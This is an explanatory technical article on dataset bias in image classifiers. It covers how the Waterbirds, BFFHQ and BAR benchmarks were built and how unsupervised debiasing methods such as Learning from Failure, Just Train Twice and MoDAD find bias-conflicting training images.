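# Evaluating debiasing methods when the bias is unknown: BAR, BFFHQ and Waterbirds

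## Dataset bias, and what it means for the bias to be unknown

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers usually build one by training a neural network on labelled examples, which nearly always contain regularities unrelated to what the classes mean. For example, photographs of waterbirds mostly show water. If such a regularity is strong enough, the network may learn to recognise the water instead of the bird, and then fail on a duck standing in a field. Researchers call the regularity a dataset bias and the attempt to prevent the failure debiasing. Neighbouring fields use other terms for much the same thing. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, groups the three terms in its title and "Clever Hans behavior" under shortcut learning.

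### How ordinary training picks up the wrong cue

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the network settings that make the average error on the training examples as small as possible. Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, write the aim as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

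where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its class, $f_\theta$ the network with settings $\theta$, and $\ell$ a loss, meaning a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every image counts equally in the average, however unusual it is.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, and 95% of each class show the bird against its usual background. The other 50 photographs have an unusual pairing. A model that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" whenever it detects water scores 95% in training. It also scores about 95% on new photographs from the same source, so the usual check on held-out data does not reveal the problem. The model scores 0% on the unusual pairings, so it scores 50%, no better than chance, on a test set with equal numbers of usual and unusual pairings.

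This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The type of bird is the *target attribute*, which the classifier is meant to recognise. The background is the *bias attribute*, which correlates with the target in the training data but doesn't define it. A waterbird on water is a *bias-aligned* sample, and a waterbird on land is a *bias-conflicting* one. The *conflict ratio* is the share of the training set that is bias-conflicting. It is 5% here, and a lower ratio means a more severe bias. A *group* contains all examples that share the same target and bias attribute values, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background give four groups. A *bias label* records an image's background, or at least whether the image is aligned or conflicting.

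*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines a bias attribute more formally, as one that leaves almost no uncertainty about the class once it is known (a conditional entropy near zero) and that a decision rule other than the intended one can detect. In the two-class example, the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.29 bits at a conflict ratio of 5%, and to about 0.05 bits at 0.5%. An aligned sample is one that the unintended rule classifies correctly. This division has no category for an image without any telltale feature, such as a bird against a plain studio backdrop. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds a third category, *bias-neutral*, for such images.

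### Why the easier cue wins

The failure comes from the order in which networks learn features. The ERM formula alone does not explain it, because a rule based on the bird would score 100% in training, five points more than a rule based on the background. The clearest evidence on learning order comes from artificial data, where researchers can set the bias themselves.

Two artificial datasets recur throughout the field. Colored MNIST starts from MNIST, a standard collection of grey handwritten digits, and adds colour. In the version by Nam and colleagues each of the ten digits has its own colour, slightly varied from image to image, and a conflicting image shows the digit in one of the other nine colours. Corrupted CIFAR-10 does the same with small photographs of ten kinds of object: each class has its own kind of image damage, such as snow, fog or coarse pixels. Conflict ratios in both run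 from 0.5% to 5%. When all combinations are equally common in a ten-class test set, only a tenth of the images are aligned, so a model that looked at nothing but colour would score 10% there. (The 50% in the bird example depends on there being two classes.)

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) uses an older dataset also called Colored MNIST, which has two colours and two classes. Its colour predicts the class label better than the digit does, so any learner that minimises training error will tend to use colour, whether or not colour is easy to learn. In the ten-colour version, the digit is the better predictor but ERM still relies on colour, which is more puzzling.

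Nam and colleagues tested whether the harm from a bias depends on how easy it is to learn by swapping the target and bias attributes. At a conflict ratio of 1%, a network trained to name the digit reached 50.3% accuracy on an unbiased test set, compared with 96.4% after unbiased training. When the network was trained to name the colour instead, with the digit as the biased cue, it reached 99.97%, compared with 100% after unbiased training. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, bias reduced accuracy from 80.0% to 22.7% for naming the object, but only from 99.6% to 98.3% for naming the type of corruption. They concluded that a bias hurts only when it is easier to learn than the target. During training, the loss on aligned images dropped quickly towards zero, while the loss on conflicting images rose at first and began to fall only after the network had fitted the aligned images.

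For photographs, Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, cut the birds out of Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, and tracked how a network responded to the bird and to the background separately. The response to the background settled much sooner. They also derive a condition for when this happens. Let $\beta^s$ be the strength of the background signal, $\beta^c$ the strength of the bird signal, and $\alpha$ the aligned share of the training set. The network learns the background first if

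$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

With 95% of images aligned, the factor in brackets is 0.9, so the background needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the bird. With 80% aligned, it must be about 1.7 times as strong, and at 50% no strength is enough. When the condition holds, there is a period early in training when the expected loss is lower than random guessing would give on aligned images and higher on conflicting ones. The proof assumes an idealised network and idealised data, so the exact threshold may not hold for a real network, though the direction of the effect fits what Nam and colleagues measured.

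Once the network has learned to classify 950 of the 1,000 images from the background, only the other 50 push it to learn to recognise the bird, and a large network can memorise those individually instead. In *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) attribute much of the difficulty that debiasing methods have with very few conflicting samples to this memorisation.

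More data may help even if the share of bias-conflicting images stays the same. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the total description includes both the learned rule and the information needed to correct its poor predictions. If 5% of images conflict with the bias, a rule based on background leaves 50 exceptions in 1,000 images but 5,000 in 100,000. A rule based on the bird takes longer to describe, but its length doesn't grow with the dataset, so at some size it gives the shorter total description. In the paper's partly artificial benchmark, networks moved from simple to complex features in the order this theory predicts.

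### Statistical bias and unfairness to people

Dataset bias is a property of a joint distribution and need not be unfair to anyone, as with water behind a bird. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, distinguish it from societal bias, such as prejudiced human judgement, because it comes from skewed data or from the way training works, generally without any intention to discriminate. They call a network biased towards an attribute, whether scenery or gender, when its predictions carry a different amount of information about that attribute than the true classes do. In practice, the predictions carry far more.

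The two senses overlap when the bias attribute describes people. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, hair colour and gender are correlated. Nam and colleagues found that an ERM classifier for hair colour reached 70.3% on a test balanced across gender and hair colour, but only 52.5% on people who did not fit the correlation. BFFHQ, a dataset of faces, deliberately correlates age with gender. Kuang and colleagues point to unintended correlations between men and skateboards in the web photographs of COCO, and between race and risk level in COMPAS, which holds the output of a commercial tool for predicting whether convicted people will reoffend.

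Dataset bias and unfairness overlap only partly. A classifier may perform poorly on a group of people because the training set included too few of them, even if their appearance is not correlated with any class. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a separate problem, attribute imbalance, and found that existing algorithms did little for it. Debiasing methods also take the class labels as given. In COMPAS the labels are themselves disputed, and a model that reproduced them equally well for every race could still be unfair.

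### What exactly is unknown

Papers on debiasing often use "unknown" bias to mean different things. Bias labels can be missing during training, validation (when researchers choose the network's settings and decide which version to keep), or testing. Even when no image has a bias label, researchers may know the type of bias, for instance that a dataset's classes are correlated with texture.

*Supervised* debiasing uses bias labels in training. Group DRO, for example, uses them to sort images into groups, then trains to reduce the loss of the group where it is highest. A second family of methods uses knowledge of the bias type instead of bias labels. ReBias targets colour and texture bias with a helper network that processes small patches of an image and can learn little besides colour and texture. This avoids the labelling, but the method is designed for one kind of bias, which someone must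 identify beforehand. *Unsupervised* debiasing uses only class labels in training. Most unsupervised methods train an auxiliary model that relies on the bias, and treat its errors as a sign that an image conflicts with the bias.

The table places six methods on this scale, drawing on comparisons by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues and in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022).

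| Method | Type of bias known | Bias labels in training | Bias labels in validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | yes | yes | yes |
| EnD | yes | yes | yes |
| ReBias | yes | no | not stated |
| Learning from Failure | no | no | yes |
| Just Train Twice | no | no | yes |
| GEORGE | no | no | no |

Sources disagree about which methods use bias supervision. Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues (2024), in *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection*, count ReBias among the methods that do, whereas Nam and colleagues describe it as free of explicit bias labels. Sources also disagree about Learning from Failure, Nam and colleagues' own method. The 2022 comparison marks it as needing neither bias labels in training nor knowledge of the bias type, and notes that its paper never specifies how the settings were chosen. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues list it as needing group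 labels in validation. Both descriptions can be right, because they concern different stages.

The last column usually gets too little attention. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) argue that methods presented as unsupervised still depend on bias labels to pick a good model. Yang and colleagues ran their benchmark with attributes known in both training and validation, in validation only, and in neither. They call the last condition the hardest and most realistic.

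Labels are likely to be missing in practice for several reasons. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) cites the domain knowledge and manual labour that annotation requires. Tsirigotis and colleagues add that annotators may be biased themselves, that privacy can make sensitive attributes unavailable, and that attributes can combine in too many ways for any realistic dataset to cover. Sometimes nobody has noticed the bias. For example, researchers had to generate images in which texture and shape conflicted to establish that classifiers trained on ImageNet, a very large photograph collection, rely on texture.

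Even a fully unsupervised method requires some knowledge of the dataset. Nam and colleagues say that theirs requires a yes-or-no judgement about whether the bias is the kind that networks learn early. It also needs some conflicting samples to exist. A method can produce a better classifier without revealing what the bias was. *BiasEdit* (2026) points out that several methods sort images into aligned and conflicting without identifying the attribute that separates them.

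### Scoring a method requires a known bias

To measure how well a classifier does on conflicting images, researchers have to know which images those are, and therefore what the bias is. Most experiments therefore only simulate an unknown bias. Researchers take a dataset whose bias they know, often because they or a colleague introduced it, withhold the bias labels from the method, and use them only for scoring. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues explicitly assume that group identities are available only at test time.

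This is a fair test of whether an algorithm can do without labels. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm would cope with an unforeseen bias, since the people who designed and tuned it generally knew which bias it would face. Nam and colleagues concede a related point, that it is hard to assess how much their scheme reduces harm without identifying the specific biases involved.

BAR, a dataset of people climbing, diving, fishing and so on, comes closest to having an unknown bias, because it has no bias labels. Pastore and colleagues could therefore report only average accuracy on it. But its makers first chose six typical pairs of action and place, then paid workers to separate the images that matched those pairs from those that did not, so the bias was still known. Benchmarks built this way don't measure biases that their makers did not plan. For example, Waterbirds consists of cut-out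 birds pasted onto scenery. A network trained on it might also respond to traces of the pasting, and accuracy on the four groups of bird and background could not isolate that effect.

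## How the three datasets were built

Testing a debiasing method requires a training set in which some cue almost always indicates the class, and a test set in which it doesn't. Photographs rarely come in that form, so each of the three datasets had to be constructed. Waterbirds is a *composite* dataset, made by cutting birds out of their original photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. BFFHQ is *subsampled* from a large collection of portraits so that age and gender are almost perfectly correlated. BAR is *selected* to cover actions that people usually photograph in one kind of place, and its training set is filled with photographs that fit the pattern.

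### Waterbirds: birds pasted onto new backgrounds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds to study the supervised method Group DRO in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The birds come from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a collection of bird photographs, each with a species label and a mask marking the bird's pixels. The backgrounds come from Places, a collection of scene photographs.

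The two classes in Waterbirds come from species names. The waterbird class consists of seabirds (albatrosses, auklets, cormorants, frigatebirds, fulmars, gulls, jaegers, kittiwakes, pelicans, puffins and terns) and a group called waterfowl (gadwalls, grebes, mallards, mergansers, guillemots and Pacific loons). All other birds are landbirds. Any mistake in this list mislabels every photograph of the species.

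They then used the masks to crop out each bird and pasted it onto a water scene (ocean or natural lake) or a land scene (bamboo forest or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. The other 5% of each group appear on the opposite background, so the conflict ratio is 5%.

Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's official split between training and test photographs, and set aside a random 20% of the training photographs for validation. That left 4,795 training images, with 56 in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. Under the 95% rule, those 56 are about 5% of the waterbirds, so the training set has about 1,120 waterbirds and 3,675 landbirds. This calculation gives the sizes of the other training groups to within about ten images. The validation estimates in the table assume the same mix of birds among the roughly 1,200 images set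 aside.

| Group | Training | Validation (estimate) | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | about 3,490 | about 460 | half of the landbirds |
| Landbird on water | about 184 | about 460 | half of the landbirds |
| Waterbird on water | about 1,065 | about 140 | half of the waterbirds |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | about 140 | half of the waterbirds |

Unlike in the training set, Sagawa and colleagues put half of each type of bird on each background in the validation and test sets. With the training proportions, the rare groups would have been too small to measure. By the estimates above, the validation set would have had only about 14 waterbirds on land. They could do this because they generated the images themselves, and they point out that nobody can do the same for the rare groups in their other datasets. They also warn that in an ordinary application the validation data might be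 as skewed as the training data, which would make tuning harder and noisier.

Two copies of Waterbirds built with the same procedure can differ. The procedure picks the validation birds at random, and a new run can also put different birds on the unusual backgrounds. With 56 waterbirds on land, swapping a few dozen images is enough to replace most of the group on which models usually do worst.

Some researchers deliberately change a dataset's composition. For their 2022 comparison of debiasing methods, Lee and colleagues prepared Waterbirds at five conflict ratios from 0.5% to 20%. Each training set keeps the original size of 4,795 images, but the number of conflicting images ranges from 24 in the most severe version to 959 in the mildest. Their test set has 8,654 images, half aligned and half conflicting. A Waterbirds score therefore means little unless the version is known.

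### BFFHQ: portraits subsampled to link age and gender

FFHQ (Flickr-Faces-HQ) is a collection of 70,000 portraits that vary widely in age, ethnicity and background. Kim, Lee and Choo (2021) built the first version of BFFHQ from it in *BiaSwap*. The target attribute is age, divided into "young" (10 to 29) and "old" (40 to 59). Leaving out people in their thirties removes many borderline cases. The bias attribute is gender. Nearly all the young people in the training set are women and nearly all the old people are men, so the conflicting images show young men and old women.

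The original training set had 19,200 images, of which 99% were aligned and about 192 were conflicting. The evaluation set had another 2,000 images, in which age and gender were uncorrelated.

Most later work uses a more heavily biased version, which Lee and colleagues released in 2021. It has the same number of training images as the original but half as many conflicting ones, with 19,104 aligned and 96 conflicting, a conflict ratio of 0.5%. Pastore and colleagues describe the release as having another 1,000 images for validation and 1,000 for testing, both balanced by age and gender. A balanced test set of that size has about 500 conflicting images. The 2021 paper scored methods only on the conflicting images, since a biased classifier could get the aligned ones right without having learned anything about age.

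The name BFFHQ covers other versions too. In their 2022 comparison, Lee and colleagues used 18,000 images for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing, at five conflict ratios. At 0.5%, their training set has 90 conflicting images. They gave the validation set the same skew, so it has only 10, whereas the 2021 release has a balanced validation set. Image size also varies. Kim and colleagues trained their classifiers on images 128 pixels square, and the 2021 paper used 224.

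A caption in *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022) gives gender as the target in BFFHQ and age as the bias, the reverse of the original. The mix-up is easy to make because nearly every training image shows a young woman or an old man, so either attribute separates the classes almost equally well. Only the class labels of the few conflicting images show that age is the target.

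The origin of the age and gender labels is unclear. Kim and colleagues list head pose, gender, age, moustache, glasses and emotion among the attributes of each face, and the 2021 paper refers to FFHQ as annotated with facial attributes. Neither identifies the people or software that produced the annotations. The people in the photographs probably didn't supply their own ages, so the labels are most likely estimates from appearance. The list of attributes looks more like the output of face-analysis software than of human annotators, though that is a guess. Pastore and colleagues describe the bias as one of "visually perceived" gender, which seems right whatever the source of the labels.

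Uncertainty about the gender labels matters more here than it would in a balanced dataset, because only 96 training images are counted as conflicting. If 1% of the 19,104 aligned images had the wrong gender label, the training set would contain about 190 more conflicting images, and the true conflict ratio would be about 1.5% rather than 0.5%. The 0.5% figure therefore depends on the accuracy of the labels, for which no error rate has been published.

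### BAR: photographs selected for a typical place

BAR (Biased Action Recognition) comes from the same paper as Learning from Failure. Nam and colleagues argued that earlier methods had assumed a tangible bias, and that debiasing research had no realistic benchmark. They began with imSitu, a collection of still images from Google Image Search with labels for action and place. They looked for actions that people tend to photograph in one kind of place, with places different enough that the place alone would reveal the action. They settled on six pairs:

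| Action | Typical place | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | rock wall | 326 | 105 |
| Diving | underwater | 520 | 159 |
| Fishing | water surface | 163 | 42 |
| Racing | paved track | 336 | 132 |
| Throwing | playing field | 317 | 85 |
| Vaulting | sky | 279 | 131 |
| Total | | 1,941 | 654 |

The BAR images came from two collections of action photographs, imSitu and Stanford 40 Actions, and from Google searches. Nam and colleagues merged some imSitu categories with similar gestures. Hurling, pitching and flinging became throwing, and carting and skidding became racing. They removed illustrations, clip art, and images with plain backgrounds or the wrong gesture for their class.

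The cleaned images had no place labels, so workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, sorted them by answering a short series of yes-or-no questions about each picture. For vaulting, a worker judged whether the picture clearly showed a person pole vaulting, then whether the background contained sky, and then drew a box around the sky. Workers were to click "Cannot find clue" if the sky didn't fill more than 90% of the background. Fishing had the same 90% rule for water. The answers divided the images into a training set of typical pairs of action and place, an evaluation set of the other valid images, and a group of invalid images. The training and evaluation sets make up the 2,595 images of BAR.

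BAR's test set consists of images that didn't match a typical pair of action and place, and not all of them necessarily conflict with the bias. Pastore and colleagues mention that many of the climbers in it are on snow or ice. Ice isn't the typical place for any of the six actions, so it doesn't push a biased classifier toward the right answer or a wrong one. Kuang and colleagues' three-way division would put such an image closer to bias-neutral than to bias-conflicting. A waterbird on land is a harder case, because its background suggests the other class. The 90% rule may also have kept some vaulters with plenty of sky behind them out of the training set. Nam and colleagues claim only that most of the images that don't match are bias-conflicting.

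BAR's official training set contains no conflicting images, by design. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) points out that nothing in BAR favours the person over the background, and that the same images and labels could equally define a task of recognising places. If every climber is on a rock wall, the training data provide no way to distinguish "climbing" from "rock wall". The few conflicting images in Waterbirds and BFFHQ resolve this ambiguity.

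Nam and colleagues found that Learning from Failure raised accuracy on the BAR test set from 51.9% to 63.0%, even though the method works by giving more weight to conflicting images and BAR's training set has none. Kim and colleagues offer the likely explanation that the training images are all biased, but to different degrees. They trained a deliberately biased classifier on BAR and looked at which images were hard for it. The hard climbing images had a lot of sky or rock that wasn't brown. The hard diving images showed people in unusual poses, and a few were black-and-white photographs. The hard fishing images included people at a lake surrounded by dense trees. Some of these pictures have atypical settings and would help a network rely less on setting, while others, such as the black-and-white ones, are merely odd. Doing well on the official BAR therefore shows that a method can exploit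 hard examples, but it is weaker evidence that the method can find conflicting ones.

### Splitting BAR again

BAR has no official validation set, so researchers have handled validation in different ways. The 2022 paper on per-sample gradients set aside 10% of the training images, which left 1,746 for training and 195 for validation. All 195 come from the set of typical pairs, so a classifier that used only the place could do well on them.

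Others have rebuilt the dataset to give it a conflict ratio. Lee and colleagues, in their 2022 comparison, made three versions:

| Nominal conflict ratio | Training (aligned + conflicting) | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,493 + 13 | 168 + 6 | 280 + 280 |
| 5% | 1,493 + 76 | 168 + 7 | 280 + 280 |
| 20% | 1,493 + 370 | 168 + 41 | 280 + 280 |

The aligned images in each version total 1,941, the size of the official training set. Lee and colleagues apparently treated every official training image as aligned and moved 280 of them into a new, balanced test set. The conflicting images presumably came from the official test set, but that set has only 654 images and the 20% version has 691 conflicting ones, so at least 37 must have come from somewhere else or appear more than once.

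These versions answer the objection that the data don't define the task, although 13 conflicting images across six classes is about two per class. They also change what a score means, because the official test set has no typical pairs, while half of the rebuilt one consists of them. Even an undebiased classifier should therefore do better on the rebuilt set. Experiments with the same ratio may still differ in dataset or training set-up. At a nominal 1%, ERM averaged 81.4% in the 2022 comparison and 68.0% in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024).

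The rebuilding also shows that BAR contains some information about bias, even though it has no bias labels. It doesn't record where each action takes place, but whether an image is in the official training or test set roughly indicates whether the action and the place match. Pastore and colleagues gave only average accuracy, while Lee and colleagues used the official split as a stand-in for bias labels and reported accuracy on conflicting images separately. They still couldn't run methods that need bias labels in training, such as EnD, because those methods require a label for the place itself. For a climber in the official test set, the split indicates only that the place isn't a typical rock wall.

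### In what sense the datasets are realistic

Pastore and colleagues call all three datasets realistic, in contrast to the synthetic Corrupted CIFAR-10. They write that researchers know the bias in synthetic data and what percentage of the data it affects, but may not know either for realistic data, which may also have unequal classes and wrong annotations.

The bias in Waterbirds and BFFHQ is known, as it is in synthetic datasets. Their makers chose the share of images that conflict with the bias, much as the makers of other datasets choose how many digits to colour. Both datasets also include a bias label for every image, which tests of unsupervised methods withhold. Of the three datasets, only BAR has no recorded bias attribute.

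Waterbirds has the least realistic images of the three datasets. Each image combines a real bird with a real background from a different photograph, which can produce unlikely scenes such as a puffin in a bamboo forest. But combining them this way makes the experiment better controlled. In ordinary photographs, a duck on water is swimming and a duck on land is standing, so posture changes with the background. In Waterbirds, the same cut-out could go on either background. If the choice is random, the background has no systematic link to posture, and a drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds is easier to interpret.

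The images in BFFHQ are real portraits, but the proportions of each kind of person are artificial. Young men and old women aren't rare in FFHQ. The 2022 version with a 20% conflict ratio uses 5,000 of them across its three sets, whereas the standard training set has 96. Gender is also correlated with other features, such as beards, make-up and hair length. A network could rely on any of these, and the gender label can't be used to tell which. In this respect, the bias in BFFHQ is more like the biases in ordinary data than the one in Waterbirds is, because a real bias attribute is seldom a single visible feature.

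Of the three datasets, BAR has the correlation that most plausibly existed before the dataset was built, since people do climb rocks and vault against the sky. About a quarter of its 2,595 images didn't match a typical pair of action and place. Nam and colleagues put all of these in the test set, which made the correlation in the training set perfect. The quarter isn't an estimate of how often such photographs occur on the web, because the researchers may have searched for unusual ones. BAR is also by far the smallest of the three datasets, with only 42 test images for fishing.

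The table gives the standard version of each dataset.

| | Waterbirds | BFFHQ | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by | Sagawa and colleagues | Kim and colleagues; standard version by Lee and colleagues (2021) | Nam and colleagues |
| Construction | composite | subsampled | selected |
| Target attribute | waterbird or landbird | young (10–29) or old (40–59) | six actions |
| Bias attribute | water or land background | perceived gender | place |
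| Training images | 4,795 | 19,200 | 1,941 |
| Conflict ratio in training | 5% | 0.5% (96 images) | 0% by design |
| Validation set | about 1,200 images, backgrounds balanced | 1,000 images, balanced | none |
| Test set | CUB's official test birds, backgrounds balanced | 1,000 images, balanced | 654 images, none a typical pair |
| Source of class labels | list of species | not named | image collections and searches, checked by workers |
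| Bias labels | yes, known from the pasting | yes, source not named | none, apart from the split itself |

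## How methods correct a bias that nobody has labelled

Without bias labels, a method has only the images and their classes to infer which training images conflict with the bias. Most methods assume that aligned images far outnumber conflicting ones and that a network learns the bias attribute before the target, so its early errors can replace the missing labels.

A method built on this idea has to find the conflicting images and then train a classifier that generalizes from them, even if there are only a few dozen.

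### Learning from Failure: two networks side by side

Learning from Failure (LfF), by Nam and colleagues, trains two networks at once on the same batches of images: an auxiliary biased model and the debiased classifier that the user keeps.

Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy (CE), which is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. LfF trains the biased model on *generalised cross-entropy* (GCE) instead:

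$$\mathrm{GCE} = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

The setting $q$ lies between 0 and 1, and GCE approaches ordinary cross-entropy as $q$ approaches 0. Its gradient, which determines how training adjusts the network, is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$. Images that the network already gets right therefore keep most of their influence on training, and images that it gets wrong lose most of theirs.

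For example, let $q = 0.7$, and suppose the biased model gives the correct class a probability $p$ of 0.95 for a waterbird on water and 0.05 for a waterbird on land. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct class's raw score has size $1 - p$, so the bird on land has 19 times the influence of the bird on water. At a conflict ratio of 5%, there are also 19 aligned images for each conflicting one, so the two groups have equal total influence and the network starts to learn from the conflicting images. GCE multiplies the influence of the bird on land by about 0.12 and that of the bird on water by about 0.96. The 19 aligned images then outweigh the conflicting one by about eight to one, and the network keeps relying on the background.

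The debiased model trains on ordinary cross-entropy, but LfF multiplies each image's loss by a weight:

$$W = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{biased}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{biased}} + \mathrm{CE}_{\text{debiased}}}$$

Suppose the debiased model currently gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 for both birds.

| | Waterbird on water (aligned) | Waterbird on land (conflicting) |
|---|---|---|
| Biased model's loss | 0.05 | 3.00 |
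| Debiased model's loss | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Weight $W$ | 0.09 | 0.85 |

The conflicting image counts about nine times as much as the aligned one. At a conflict ratio of 5%, these weights would raise the conflicting images' share of the total weight from 5% to about 33%. At BFFHQ's 0.5%, they would raise it only to about 4.5%. The difference in weight also shrinks during training, because an aligned image has a weight of 0.5 once the two models are equally confident about it.

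The special loss was essential to LfF's gains. At a conflict ratio of 1%, LfF reached 74.0% accuracy on an unbiased Colored MNIST test set. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased model with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy fell to 49.9%, about the same as ERM's 50.3%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, accuracy was 41.4% for LfF, 25.2% with ordinary cross-entropy and 22.7% for ERM.

LfF works best when few images are hard for reasons other than the bias, because it can also give a high weight to a blurred or mislabelled photograph.

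### Just Train Twice: a list of early mistakes

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, did without the special loss and the simultaneous training. Their method, JTT, trains an ordinary ERM model for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data) and lists the training images that it misclassifies. It then trains a second model with extra weight on the list, $E$:

$$J = \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(x,y) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(x,y)$$

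JTT repeats each listed image $\lambda$ times. It has to stop training the first model early, because a fully trained network could memorise every image and leave the list empty.

The published figures for Waterbirds imply a list of about 260 images, which breaks down roughly as follows.

| Group | Training images | On JTT's list (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 |
| Landbird on water | about 184 | about 69 |
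| Waterbird on water | about 1,065 | about 137 |
| Landbird on land | about 3,490 | about 4 |

JTT's list catches nearly all the waterbirds on land but misses most of the landbirds on water. More than half of the listed images are bias-aligned. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because only 23% of the training images are waterbirds, so the first model makes more mistakes on waterbirds in general. The aligned waterbirds still help, since removing them from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Some of JTT's benefit on Waterbirds therefore seems to come from correcting unequal class sizes. Replacing each listed image with another from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups matters more than which images are on the list.

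Liu and colleagues also tried updating the list during the second round of training, using the second model's current errors. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs and 88.6% with updates every 50. They concluded that the list should stay fixed, although they had no theory of why.

JTT relies on a stopping point at which the first model has learned the bias but not yet memorised the exceptions. Liu and colleagues used bias labels in the validation set to find that point.

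### Keeping the auxiliary model biased

The quality of the auxiliary model limits both methods. In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) compared LfF's biased model with one trained using real bias labels, on versions of Colored MNIST and BFFHQ with 1% conflicting images. LfF's model did better on unbiased test images, which suggests that it had learned more than the bias it was meant to capture. It also separated the weights of aligned and conflicting images less clearly, and the final classifier was less accurate.

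One proposed explanation is that images that conflict with the bias act like mislabelled examples for a model that is learning it. In BFFHQ, a man labelled "young" contradicts the rule that women are young and men are old, and pushes the model towards learning age. Generalised cross-entropy (GCE) reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

BiasEnsemble removes images suspected of conflicting with the bias from the biased model's training set. It first trains several biased models (five in the paper's example) briefly from different random starting points. Each model flags an image if it gives the correct class a probability below a threshold, and BiasEnsemble discards the images that a majority flag. A new biased model then trains on the remaining images. The debiased model still trains on all the images, using the biased model to weight them, so BiasEnsemble can be added to LfF and similar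 methods.

A vote among several biased models helps because a bias attribute may consist of several visible features. In experiments, one model judged gender mainly from the lips and another from the hair. The model that relied on hair might flag a young woman with short hair as bias-conflicting, although she is bias-aligned. Results with a single model varied widely between runs. Averaging several biased models without discarding any images worked less well than the vote, because each model gradually learned the target from the bias-conflicting images.

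In *Diffusing DeBias*, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) train the biased model only on generated images. They first train a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. It takes the class as an input, and when given "waterbird" it nearly always produces a bird on water. They then generate 1,000 images per class and train the biased model on them with ordinary cross-entropy. The biased model can't memorise the 56 real waterbirds on land because it never sees them.

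One version of the method uses this model in place of LfF's biased model to calculate $W$. The other flags a real image as conflicting if the model misclassifies it with a loss more than three standard deviations above the average. It then gives these flags to Group DRO, the supervised method, in place of true bias labels.

Diffusing DeBias assumes that roughly 95% or more of the images are aligned with the bias, so that the generator's typical picture of a class also shows the bias. It also needs enough images to train a generator, and Ciranni and colleagues warn that picture quality may fall on small datasets. Training the generator on BFFHQ took about 14 hours on one graphics processor.

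### MoDAD: conflicting images as outliers

MoDAD (Model Debiasing with Anomaly Detection), from Pastore and colleagues, looks at the biased model's internal features as well as its errors. In a biased network, the aligned images of a class should have similar features, because they share the bias attribute. Conflicting images should then be outliers, which existing anomaly-detection algorithms can find. The method has five steps:

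1. Train a network with GCE for a fixed number of epochs (30 for BAR and BFFHQ, 50 for Waterbirds). If the classes are unequal in size, sample the smaller ones more often.
2. Pass every training image through the network and record the 128 numbers that its last hidden layer produces.
3. For each class, fit a *one-class support vector machine* to the features of the images that the network classified correctly. This algorithm learns a boundary around the bulk of a set of points without needing examples of outliers.
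4. Score every image in the class and flag the lowest scores as conflicting.
5. Take a second network, already trained with ERM, and fine-tune it on batches with about as many flagged images as unflagged ones. Add three randomly altered copies of each flagged image, so that flagged images outnumber the others four to one.

The score in step 4 is

$$s(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i) - \lambda$$

where $K$ measures how similar image $x$ is to each fitted image $x_i$, and the algorithm learns $\alpha_i$ and $\lambda$. A typical member of the class scores high. Normally a score below zero marks an outlier, but MoDAD sets its own threshold for each class. The share of images that it flags is half of the network's error rate on that class. If the network misclassified 80 of 1,000 images, MoDAD would flag the 40 with the lowest scores.

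This threshold strongly affects accuracy. Pastore and colleagues configured the algorithm so that its standard threshold leaves roughly half of the fitted images outside it, which is far too many when only 5% conflict with the bias. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at that ratio, accuracy was 37.9% with the standard threshold, 39.9% with plain ERM and 50.5% with MoDAD's threshold. However, MoDAD's threshold is cautious and would miss half of the conflicting images if they were exactly the ones the network got wrong.

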